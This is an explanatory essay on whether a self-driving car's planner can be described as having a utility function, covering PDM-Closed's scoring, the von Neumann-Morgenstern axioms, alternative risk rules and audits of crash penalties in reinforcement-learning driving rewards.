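# Can a self-driving car's planner be described as having a utility function?

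## How a driving planner chooses, and the claim that "utility" does not fit it

A self-driving car's planner is the software that chooses the trajectory the car will try to follow. A trajectory is a path with a time assigned to every point, so it determines speed as well as direction. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, predict what would happen if the car drove each one, assign each prediction a numerical cost, and output the candidate with the lowest cost.

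Economists and decision theorists use "utility" for a numerical scale behind choices. Strictly, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected value ranks gambles in the same order as someone's preferences do. People who theorise about artificial agents borrowed the term, and it seems to fit a driving planner easily, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, which can be called utility. In a May 2012 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, a contributor disputed this, suggesting that a system such as a self-driving car may be impossible to describe with "utility" as the forum's writers used the word.

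### From the sensors to the steering wheel

*Vehicle Motion Planning using Data-Driven Simulation* (Dauner, 2023), a master's thesis from Tübingen, describes the four-module pipeline that dominated the industry at the time. Perception turns camera images and laser-scanner returns into an estimated scene, in which every car, cyclist and pedestrian is a labelled box with a position, a heading and a speed. Prediction estimates how those boxes will move over the next few seconds. The planner receives the predicted scene as a list of boxes and numbers and works out a trajectory through it, which a controller converts into steering, acceleration and braking. The main alternative, end-to-end driving, learns the whole step from sensor data to trajectory.

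For a candidate trajectory *x*, a forward model *g*, which is a small simulator, predicts what would happen if the car drove *x*. A cost function *h*, written by engineers, converts that predicted outcome into a number. Together they form one function, *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)), and a solver searches for the *x* that minimizes *f*.

*Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus, 2018) sorts traditional solvers into three groups. Lattice planners lay out a regular set of possible motions and check each for collisions. Randomised planners grow a tree of sampled motions, which covers large spaces but takes a lot of computation. Constrained optimisation adjusts a trajectory until no small change lowers its cost. It produces smooth driving, but unless the problem is convex (has a single valley), it guarantees only a trajectory with a lower cost than its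 neighbours. The planner's choice is therefore the lowest-cost trajectory its solver found, which may not be the lowest-cost one possible, and two cars with the same *h* but different solvers can drive differently.

Engineers can put almost anything into *h*, including traffic rules. Schwarting and colleagues describe a car that has to overtake an illegally parked vehicle and must break some rule to do so. If the rules are penalties in the cost function, the solver can select which one to break as it makes any other choice, by searching for the lowest total cost.

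The car then usually drives only the start of the chosen trajectory. A fraction of a second later, new sensor data arrive and the planner solves the whole problem again from the car's new position. Engineers call this model predictive control. They also call it receding-horizon control, because the stretch of future the planner considers moves along with the car.

Cost-minimising planners are old, and Look (2026) notes in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* that researchers widely regard them as outdated. In a photorealistic simulator, he replaced the learned planner in an end-to-end model called UniAD with each of sixteen such planners, keeping the same perception system. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower; six of the nine gains were larger than two standard errors. Cost-minimising planners are therefore still a viable engineering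 choice, though not the only one.

### A published planner: PDM-Closed

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model), a planner simple enough to analyze completely. Their entry, which used it for short-range driving, beat 24 others to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge. nuPlan is a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of recorded human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It gives the planner a detailed map and ready-made boxes marking everything on the road, so perception errors do not affect its driving.

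PDM-Closed first runs a shortest-path search through the map's graph of lanes to find a centreline to follow. It then makes a crude forecast of the scene by assuming that every object keeps its current speed and heading for eight seconds. To save time, it considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 static objects. It treats red traffic lights on the route as stationary obstacles.

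The candidates come from the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old that sets the car's acceleration at

acceleration = *a* · [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*v* is the present speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the target gap; *a* and δ are constants that engineers choose by hand. On an empty road, the car speeds up until *v* is close to *v*₀. Behind another car, it accelerates less as the gap shrinks towards *s*\*. When both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, *s*\* is 16 metres (one metre plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds). PDM-Closed runs the formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along each of three lines, the centreline and a parallel line one metre to either side. This produces fifteen candidates, each covering four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second.

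Each candidate next goes through a copy of nuPlan's controller and a "bicycle model", which treats the car as two wheels in line, with the front one steering. Together they simulate how the car would move if it tried to follow the candidate. This movement can differ from the candidate because controllers drift. The simulated movement, laid over the forecast boxes, is *g*(*x*).

The scoring follows nuPlan's published marking scheme, which Dauner sets out in full. With the terms and weights that PDM-Closed keeps, it comes to

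score = *C* · *A* · *D* · (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*K*) / 12

- *C* is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian.
- *A* is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area, otherwise 0.
- *D* falls from 1 to 0.5 once the car has travelled more than two metres against the direction of traffic, and to 0 after six.
- *P* is progress along the centreline.
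- *T* is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds away from a collision at present speeds, otherwise 0.
- *K* is 1 if accelerations, jerks and turning rates stay inside bounds that the challenge's organisers took from human driving, otherwise 0.

The planner picks the highest score, so its coded cost *h* is this score with a minus sign. *Mosaic* (2026), a later planning paper that uses the same benchmark, describes the safety terms as gates, meaning that a violation multiplies everything else by zero and no amount of progress can make up for it. The solver computes all fifteen scores and takes the best. A separate rule then applies outside the scoring. If even the best-scoring option is predicted to cause a collision within two seconds, the planner discards it and brakes with maximum force. A complete cycle took 91 milliseconds on the team's computer.

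Dauner measures the progress term *P* as a ratio to the candidate that gets furthest without a safety violation, so a trajectory's score depends on which others are in the batch. In an invented example, one candidate covers 30 metres uncomfortably and another covers 15 metres comfortably, both at a safe distance from everything. The faster scores (5 + 5 + 0)/12 and the slower (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12, so the faster wins, 10 twelfths to 9.5. Now add a third candidate that covers 60 metres and fails on comfort and time to collision, but breaks no gate. It scores only 5 twelfths, but it becomes the reference for progress and halves the other two's progress terms. The slower of those two now wins, 8.25 twelfths to 7.5. The score PDM-Closed gives a trajectory therefore depends on more than that trajectory's predicted outcome.

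On Val14, the team's test set of 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the car. The Intelligent Driver Model alone scored 76 and 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecast, the score with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 86. Removing the sideways candidates lowered it only to 89, and removing the range of speeds lowered it to 88. The forecast therefore improves the planner's driving even though it is crude, but it helps to generate the candidates as well as to judge them. PDM-Closed does not drive like the people in the recordings. It scored 42 on a separate test of how closely a planner's output matches the human's trajectory, while a small neural network scored 86.

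The closed-loop scores should be discounted because PDM-Closed selects trajectories with what Look calls a copy of the benchmark metric. On Test14-hard, which other researchers assembled from scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed, it drops to 65.1 and 75.2, while one of Look's textbook planners, which uses its own cost function, gets 75.3 and 79.3. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it in rare situations such as overtaking a parked car, where it scored 42%, still the best result of any planner in that test. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark in other cities, its non-reactive score fell from 92.84 to 48.07. PDM-Closed is good at raising its own score, but whether a high score means good driving depends on how well the scoring and the forecast suit the place.

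### A pedestrian at a crossing

PDM-Closed doesn't use probabilities. It makes one forecast for each road user, and a candidate trajectory either collides with a road user in that forecast or doesn't. Discussions of utility are mostly about gambles, so an invented planner with round numbers is more convenient for testing whether the term fits.

A car nears a crossing where a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The planner can keep speed, slow down, or stop. Each option has a cost for delay and discomfort, and the forward model estimates the probability that it leads to a collision. The engineers have set the cost of a collision at 1,000.

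| Candidate | Delay and discomfort | Probability of collision | Probability × 1,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down | 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 4 |
| Stop | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The car slows down. This choice depends on both the weights and the probabilities. Changing the collision cost alone would be enough to change it: at 100, the totals would be 1, 3.1 and 8, and the car would keep its speed; at 10,000, they would be 100, 13 and 8, and it would stop.

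Engineers have proposed this sort of calculation for real cars. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent now owned by Google, deals with manoeuvres that a driverless car might make to see better, such as changing lanes for a clearer view of a traffic light. The method multiplies the magnitude of each bad event that might result by its probability, adds up the products into a risk cost, and subtracts that from the expected gain in information. Teller and Lombrozo filed the application on 14 May 2012, two days after the LessWrong post appeared. The patent is not evidence that any car used the method.

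PDM-Closed would probably treat the same crossing differently. Its forecast assumes that pedestrians keep their current speed, so a pedestrian who is standing still stays at the kerb for all eight seconds. No candidate hits her, so all of them pass the gates, and the one that makes the most progress tends to win. The car would keep its speed, because its forward model doesn't include the possibility that she steps out. Results from other tests are consistent with this but don't prove it. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, PDM-Closed did worse with jaywalkers than the Intelligent Driver Model alone, though the paper attributes this to the short horizon over which PDM-Closed compares speeds. *Shift & Drift* shows it continuing a right turn among many pedestrians and colliding.

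### The argument of "Practical tools and agents"

The post that denied the fit between planners and "utility" went up on 12 May 2012 under the handle private_messaging. It set out to explain a technical point behind a critique that Holden Karnofsky had published the day before, in which, as *Tools versus agents* quotes him, a tool calculates the best action and displays it while an agent calculates it and executes it. The post is short and its steps are partly implicit. As premises and a conclusion they run like this:

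1. In engineering practice a utility function is a mathematical function *f*(*x*), and a solver finds the *x* at which it is highest or lowest. The *x* usually encodes an action. The function may have the form *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* computes a future state of the world and *h* its worth.
2. A self-driving car fits this pattern. Its *f* measures risk, discomfort and time along a path in a driving simulator, and the solver minimises it.
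3. "Utility" as LessWrong's writers discuss it ranges over the real world, and they define it in ordinary words that convey an intention. A formal definition, from the bottom up, may not exist.
4. So it may be very difficult or impossible to describe a system such as a self-driving car in terms of that second notion.

PDM-Closed fits the first two premises almost exactly, with two small exceptions: the emergency brake lies outside *f*, and the progress term makes *f* depend on the whole batch of candidates. It also illustrates the post's distinction between a mathematical function and words that convey intent. In PDM-Closed, "comfort" is a set of numerical limits, and braking harder than 4.05 metres per second squared breaks one of them whatever the passengers feel. "Collision" means that two boxes overlap under conditions that make the car responsible, so there is no penalty when another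 box runs into the car while the car is standing still. A person who asks for a safe and comfortable ride means something else, which they would have trouble writing down.

The third premise is weaker because it is a claim about how a community talks, and the post gives no examples. Decision theory's definition of utility is as mathematical as anything in a planner, so a LessWrong writer who had that definition in mind would not recognise the description. A commenter on the post objected instead that if a system's architecture really maximises a utility function, then saying the system "wants" something has a clear meaning, more so than for a neural network. On this view, the vagueness of a utility function for a general intelligence is a sign that hard work remains, and the simplicity of the driving case does not weaken the idea.

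The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. One notion can describe instances of another even if the two have different definitions. Economists, for example, describe shoppers with utility functions although no shopper has one written down. Getting from the third premise to the fourth line requires a further premise, such as that a notion of utility describes a machine only if some part of the machine computes it, or that the forum's notion gives wrong predictions about the car. The post argues for neither, though its wording is cautious ("may well be the case").

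The post says that combining a solver with sensors, actuators and a part that keeps the model up to date can produce an agent like a self-driving car, but that the solver itself is not agent-like. Its simplest example is a cannon in a vacuum, where the task is to find the elevation that lands the ball closest to the target. Over level ground, a ball that leaves at *v* metres per second and elevation θ lands *v*² sin(2θ)/9.8 metres away. For a muzzle speed of 100 metres per second and a target at 500 metres, sin(2θ) has to be 0.49, so θ is about 15 degrees. This calculation minimises the distance between the ball and the target, but nothing in it pursues the target. In the comments, the author applied the same idea to larger systems. The function and the solver together can work like the animal-style agents people naturally imagine, but the solver alone does not, and it has no further utility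 of its own to raise.

The claim that "utility" does not fit the planner is thus several claims, some of which may be true and others false. One question is whether the coded cost *h* meets decision theory's conditions for a utility function, at least on the outcomes that *g* can produce. Another, for an observer who cannot inspect the software, is whether some utility function fits the way the car drives, and whether only one does. A third is what the numbers represent, since the planner at the crossing assigns a cost to a predicted collision between boxes that stand in for physical objects, including the pedestrian. "Agent" might apply to the solver, the planner or the whole car, depending on the definition, and a further question is which goals one can ascribe to any of them without predicting behaviour that never occurs. Finally, some planners learned from a cost during training but compute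 none on the road, so if "utility" describes them at all, it must do so without an *h*.

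## Whether a cost function is a utility function

Decision theory's conditions for a utility function come from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

### Four axioms and what follows from them

Their theorem is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and every candidate at the pedestrian crossing is one. Slowing down, for instance, gives a 0.999 chance of getting across at a cost of 3 and a 0.001 chance of paying that 3 and hitting the pedestrian as well. For a machine, "prefers X to Y" can simply mean that it would pick X if X and Y were the only options. The theorem puts four conditions on such preferences, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in a forum post, *There are no coherence theorems*:

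1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in the chooser's ranking, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Continuity: if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then some gamble between X and Z ranks above Y, and some other gamble between X and Z ranks below Y.
4. Independence: if X ranks above Y, then a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise ranks above a gamble that gives Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise, whatever Z is.

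A chooser's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*. Only the scale and zero point of *u* are arbitrary, so the only other functions that work are those of the form *a*·*u* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way.

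At the crossing, multiplying every cost by ten and adding seven would change none of the car's choices. Squaring every cost would make the car stop instead of slowing down, because the expected squared costs are 10,000 for keeping speed, about 1,015 for slowing down and 64 for stopping. This happens even though squaring keeps the sure outcomes in the same order, since a bigger cost has a bigger square. Utilities therefore determine both how outcomes rank from best to worst and how much risk of a bad outcome the chooser will accept for a given gain.

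A planner that minimises the expected value of one fixed, real-valued cost satisfies all four axioms. Expected costs are real numbers, and any two real numbers stand in some order, which gives completeness and transitivity. The other two axioms hold because the expected cost of a mixture is the mixture of the expected costs:

E[cost of the mixture] = *p* · E[cost of X] + (1 − *p*) · E[cost of Z]

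If X has a lower expected cost than Y, replacing Y with X lowers this sum by *p* times the difference, whatever Z is, so independence holds. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the sum takes every value between the cost of Z and the cost of X, so continuity holds too. The utility function is the negative of the cost function.

For the planner at the crossing, then, minus *h* is a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, at least over the outcomes that its forward model can produce. In that sense, the conclusion of the LessWrong post is false of this planner. But the same result holds for any fixed *h*, even one that gives collisions a negative cost, because the axioms require only that preferences be consistent.

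PDM-Closed fits the theorem less well. The theorem assumes a single preference relation that doesn't change with the other options available, but the progress term makes PDM-Closed's ranking of trajectories depend on the rest of the batch. PDM-Closed also treats its single forecast as certain, so it never chooses between gambles, and the continuity and independence axioms place no constraint on its choices. Squaring its scores would leave every trajectory it picks unchanged, so the scores order outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another.

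### Planners built on other rules

Engineers often want something other than the lowest expected cost. In Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, the complaint is that expected cost is mostly a mathematical convenience where safety is at stake, and they ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car doesn't crash on average. Here is what four rules would do at the crossing:

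| Rule | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 10 | 4 | 8 | Slow down |
| Lowest collision probability, with delay and discomfort as a tie-breaker | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | Stop |
| Least delay and discomfort, with a collision probability of at most 0.005 | over the limit | 3 | 8 | Slow down |
| Lowest average cost over the worst 1% of cases | 1,000 | 103 | 8 | Stop |

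At this one crossing, the last three rules can't be distinguished from expected-cost minimisation, because a planner that minimises expected cost also stops if the collision cost is 10,000. The differences appear only across several choices.

The second rule gives strict priority to avoiding crashes, which violates continuity. A planner might have to choose between a sure arrival at cost 8 and a gamble that ends in either an arrival at cost 3 or a crash. If a collision costs 1,000, the planner takes the gamble when the chance of a crash is below about 0.005. If a collision costs a billion, the chance must be below about five in a billion. With any finite collision cost, the planner takes the gamble if the chance of a crash is small enough. Under strict priority it chooses the sure arrival however small that chance is, so no finite cost reproduces the rule. An infinite cost doesn't either,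 because every option with any risk of a crash would have the same infinite expected cost. On a wet road where even braking carries some risk, the planner would rank a one-in-a-million chance of a crash equal to an even chance.

Strict priority also has a practical drawback. Two computed probabilities almost never tie exactly, so the planner almost never uses the tie-breaker, and the car accepts any delay for any reduction in risk. Majumdar and Pavone make the same point about worst-case planning, noting that a car whose goal is never to crash would stay in the garage.

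Thresholds can soften the rule. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a learned driver with four goals in strict order (correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules, comfort), each with a threshold that someone has to tune by hand. Another way is to turn the ranks into weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) arranges driving objectives in a hierarchy and adds them up, with each level weighted a quarter as much as the one above. That restores continuity, because enough comfort can now outweigh a little progress. The paper also places progress high in the hierarchy, since a low weight could teach the car to stand still.

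Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, extend the idea of priority with rulebooks, which the self-driving company nuTonomy used to specify what its cars should do. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. A speed rule can count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against harm can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid a collision. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked.

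In one example of a rulebook, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four options. It can stop behind the obstacle (*a*), squeeze past within its lane (*b*), or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or a longer path (*c* and *d*). The top rule is not to get stuck. Below it come lane keeping and clearance from obstacles, with no ranking between those two, and path length comes last. Every other option beats *a*, and *c* beats *d*. But the rulebook does not rank *b* against *c*, because *b* stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle, while *c* leaves the lane but keeps enough clearance.

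Thornley gives a test that distinguishes this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it improves slightly. If *b* became ten metres shorter, the rulebook would still not rank the two options, because path length ranks below the two rules in conflict. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out. The car's planner does not have this gap, because developers add priorities until the order is total before the planner uses it. With lane keeping on top the order is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and with clearance on top it is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. As Censi and colleagues note, a rulebook whose rules have a single order of priority ranks outcomes as a dictionary orders words, by the first difference. If engineers extend this strict priority to gambles by comparing expected violations one rule at a time, it breaks continuity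 in the way already described.

The third rule in the table, a limit on the probability of collision, breaks independence. A planner with this rule minimises delay and discomfort and accounts for collisions only through the limit. It prefers slowing down to keeping speed, because keeping speed has zero cost but carries a 0.01 chance of collision, which is over the limit. Mixing each option half-and-half with stopping reverses this preference. The mixture of slowing and stopping has an expected cost of 5.5, while the mixture of keeping speed and stopping has an expected cost of 4 and a collision probability of exactly 0.005, which the limit permits. No expected-cost planner could make both choices, since the first requires a collision cost above 333 and the second requires one below 333.

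A traffic light can act as a coin flip between two manoeuvres. Suppose a light just before the crossing turns red half the time and forces the car to stop. From a distance, the planner's best plan is to keep its speed if the light is green. When the light turns green, the planner solves the problem again, calculates a collision probability of 0.01, and slows the car down. It has changed its plan although nothing unexpected has happened. An expected-cost planner never does this, because the best action once the light is green is also the best action to plan in advance for a green light.

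Engineers call such limits chance constraints. Majumdar and Pavone consider them suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not for costs that vary, because a chance constraint doesn't account for how far a cost exceeds its threshold. They recommend a family of measures that includes conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst cases. International banking supervisors adopted this measure for market risk in 2014. The last row of the table shows it for the worst 1% of cases. For slowing down, that 1% consists of the 0.1% of cases with a collision, at 1,003 each, and 0.9% without one, at 3 each, which averages 103.

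This measure also violates independence. It scores stopping at 8 and slowing down at 103, so the planner prefers stopping. If both options also carry the same 1% chance that a lorry runs into the car from behind, at a cost of 5,000, that collision accounts for all of the worst 1% of outcomes. Both options then score 5,000, and the planner is indifferent. Independence requires the planner to still prefer stopping, because the added risk is the same for both options.

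Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms of their own, which they regard as requirements for any sensible assessment of a robot's risk. They imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. If the owner faces an extra fixed charge, the deposit should rise by exactly that charge, and if every cost doubles, so should the deposit. Conditional value at risk and expected cost both satisfy all six axioms. Expected squared cost does not, because doubling every cost quadruples it. The two sets of axioms therefore allow different kinds of caution. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms let a planner rescale costs so that large ones count more than proportionally, but not give extra weight to the worst cases just because they are the worst. Majumdar and Pavone's axioms allow that extra weight but not the rescaling, which Majumdar and Pavone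 call "cost function hacking". Both pairs present their axioms as requirements of rationality, so an engineer who asks for a rational planner still has to choose between the two sets.

### Who could exploit a car

According to a well-known argument, breaking the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is a defect in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has argued for years that a system which doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser will end up with less than it could have had, by its own standards. The simplest case is a chooser that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can charge it a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it holds what it started with and is three pennies poorer. On this argument, capable systems will avoid such losses, so people will be able to describe them as maximising expected utility.

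Thornley replies that no theorem establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve losses. Money pump arguments do involve losses, but they need extra assumptions about how the chooser behaves, and he thinks the one for completeness fails. That argument uses three options: A, a slightly worse version A⁻, and B. The chooser has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It passes up A for the chance of B and then trades B for A⁻. Neither step goes against its preferences, but it ends up with A⁻ when it could have had A.

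A driving planner could do this without any trader. Suppose a car used the obstacle rulebook with its gap left in, and chose arbitrarily wherever the rulebook didn't rank the options. It might start to pass the obstacle within its lane, replan and move out towards the line, then replan and move back. It would still pass within its lane, but on a longer path than if it had kept to its first plan.

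Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that ranks below one the chooser has already turned down. This blocks every money pump for completeness. He assumes that strict preferences are transitive and that the chooser knows in advance which choices lie ahead and can predict its own later choices. Under these assumptions, the policy never forces the chooser to act against a preference. Yudkowsky answers that a chooser with no preference between two goods won't object to a swap, so a trader can always push it in the direction that completes the cycle. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for all four axioms, objects that A is no longer available at the second choice, so the chooser then has no reason to avoid A⁻. Thornley grants that this may matter for what rationality requires, but his claim is about what advanced systems will do, and they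 could well follow the policy.

Thornley seems to be right that a car can avoid the loss. Programmers would have to write his policy into the planner, though, because a planner that solves each problem from scratch keeps no record of the options it has turned down. nuTonomy's method avoids the problem by closing the gap beforehand. None of this helps with the other axioms, and neither does *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024). It assumes that the present state and action completely determine the next state, so it has no bearing on the choice between an expected cost and a probability limit.

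The planner with the probability limit can also choose a route that is worse by its own standards. Suppose the traffic-light example also has a side street with a cost of 5 and no risk of collision. From a distance, the planner stays on the main road because its plan to keep its speed on green has an expected cost of 4, which is less than 5. But it slows down when it reaches a green light, so staying actually has an expected cost of 5.5 and a 0.0005 chance of collision, both worse than the side street. A planner that could predict that it would slow down would have taken the side street.

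However, nobody collects the difference, because a money pump needs someone who knows the planner's preferences and can offer it a series of trades, and a driving planner's options come from its own candidate generator and the layout of the road. People can still exploit a car by stepping out in front of it, knowing it will brake. This works on any cautious car, including one that minimises expected cost perfectly. It depends on what the cost function penalises, so fixing an axiom violation would not prevent it.

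So violating an axiom is a real drawback for a driving planner, but usually a small one, and engineers can have good reasons to accept it. A regulator can read a limit of 0.005 directly, whereas the tolerance implied by a collision cost of 1,000 has to be calculated, and people who skip the calculation can misjudge it badly.

### What published rewards imply about crashes

Reinforcement learning trains a driving program by trial and error. The program drives in a simulator, receives a number called a reward at every step, and adjusts itself to increase the total over a drive. This total is in effect a cost with its sign reversed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, treat it as a utility function. They then use decision theory to check what preferences are implied by the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They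 reconstructed the reward in detail for ten of these, mostly by writing to the researchers.

In the first of their eight checks, Knox and colleagues look for rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of measuring results. Such reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour is best. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the ten they studied closely, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it was safe.

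The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The drive that ended in a crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards with enough information for the comparison.

In the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, as Knox and colleagues record it, each metre of progress earns 1 point and the worst possible collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route, but a car that crashes halfway still scores more than one that never sets off. Another of the ten rewards subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a car loses as many points by waiting ten seconds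 behind an obstacle as by driving into it.

Passing the second check isn't enough, because a reward can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still accept far too much risk. The third check uses the continuity axiom. If a successful trip ranks above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, then there is some probability of success *p* at which the chooser is indifferent between staying parked and taking its chances on the road:

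*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash)

*G* is the total reward for a drive. The solution, called an indifference point, is the crash rate above which not driving has the higher expected reward. At the pedestrian crossing, the cost function assigns 8 to stopping and 1,000 to a collision, so the planner is indifferent between stopping and keeping its speed when the chance of a collision is 8 in 1,000. It would therefore accept hitting a pedestrian in one of every 125 crossings, even though a collision cost of 1,000 may look severe next to single-digit costs for delay.

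One of the audited rewards, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Suppose a crossing takes ten seconds and refusing to drive scores zero. A successful crossing then scores 0.5 and a crash halfway scores −10.25, so the break-even crash probability is 0.5/10.75, or nearly 5%. Knox and colleagues convert such figures into kilometres per collision by multiplying the length of a trip by *p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5, where *p* is the probability of crossing safely and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip that ends in the crash. The result here is 21 trip lengths per collision. At a junction 50 metres across, driving would therefore score as well on average as refusing to drive, even with a collision about every kilometre.

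For human drivers, Knox and colleagues used estimates of police-reported collisions by age group in the United States, where 16- and 17-year-olds do worst and people in their fifties do best. As a lower bound on what society tolerates, they added a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose risk they put at 37 times that of a sober one. Even by the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, or 74,000 times as often as the sober one. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.

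A serious objection to this check is that a program that has only begun to learn crashes constantly. If the penalty for crashing is very large, its best policy may be not to drive at all, and it will never improve. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that when the reward contained only a collision penalty, training converged on policies with speeds near zero. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can begin with a reasonably competent driver, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The true value should not depend on how well the program currently drives. This seems right if the reward is meant to express what people want from the car. In practice, though, many researchers use the reward as a training tool. All eight teams that explained their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

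A low indifference point therefore shows that the reward would give bad driving a favorable score, but it doesn't prove that the trained car drives badly. If the car drives well, something other than the reward must be responsible. The audit is probably the best case for treating a driving cost as a utility function, because it turned weights that mean nothing individually into a crash rate and revealed a fault that the researchers who chose the weights had missed or tolerated.

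Whether a cost function is a utility function also depends on the axioms of expected utility theory. A planner that gives strict priority to avoiding crashes violates the continuity axiom, because no crash probability above zero would make it indifferent between standing still and driving on. PDM-Closed has no definite indifference point either. Its scoring formula gives 1 to a perfect drive and 7/12 to standing still while another candidate makes progress. If it averaged these scores over possible outcomes, it would accept up to a 42% chance of a serious collision for an otherwise perfect drive rather than stand still, even though a serious collision multiplies the whole score by zero. If it averaged the squares of the scores, it would accept up to 66%. PDM-Closed never averages over outcomes, so it drives the same way with either score, and its attitude to risk is undefined until someone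 decides how it should average.

Abouelazm and colleagues looked for other ways to validate driving rewards for their 2024 review and found only these checks, which they consider hard to carry out by hand in complex traffic. Most of the rewards they reviewed add up their terms. Their own 2025 reward gives +50 for reaching the goal accurately, −50 for a collision at top speed and nothing for running out of time. Leaving out the rewards and penalties at each step, driving has the same average reward as waiting if half the trips end in a top-speed crash and the other half reach the goal accurately. Adding a term for risky closeness to other road users cut collisions at simulated junctions by an average of 21 percentage points, but the car still crashed in 19.6% of runs in light traffic and 38.8% in heavy traffic.

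Other recent reward functions have similarly small penalties for crashes. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying put scores zero and only these terms count, driving has the same expected reward as staying put when 62.5% of trips end with the car hitting a pedestrian and the rest end in arrival. Training can limit risk by other means, so this figure describes the reward, not the trained planner's behavior. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a term that instead favors staying parked. It gives a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car collects for as long as the simulation runs.

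Collision penalties are also hard to compare between papers, because a utility function has no natural unit. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two otherwise identical networks, one on a simple reward with a collision weight of 0.5 and the other on a more complex reward with a weight of 3.0. Whether the second is six times as strict depends on the size of the other terms in each reward. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision replaces the reward for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5 and also cancels the reward the car could have expected afterwards, so the total penalty is larger when that expected reward is higher.

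In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the network as an input, to fill their simulator with varied drivers. Reaching a waypoint always earns 0.25. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is twice the weight, so a driver with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 by hitting another car, less than it gains from the next waypoint. Each setting of the weights defines its own utility function, and the same trained network has to drive under all of them.

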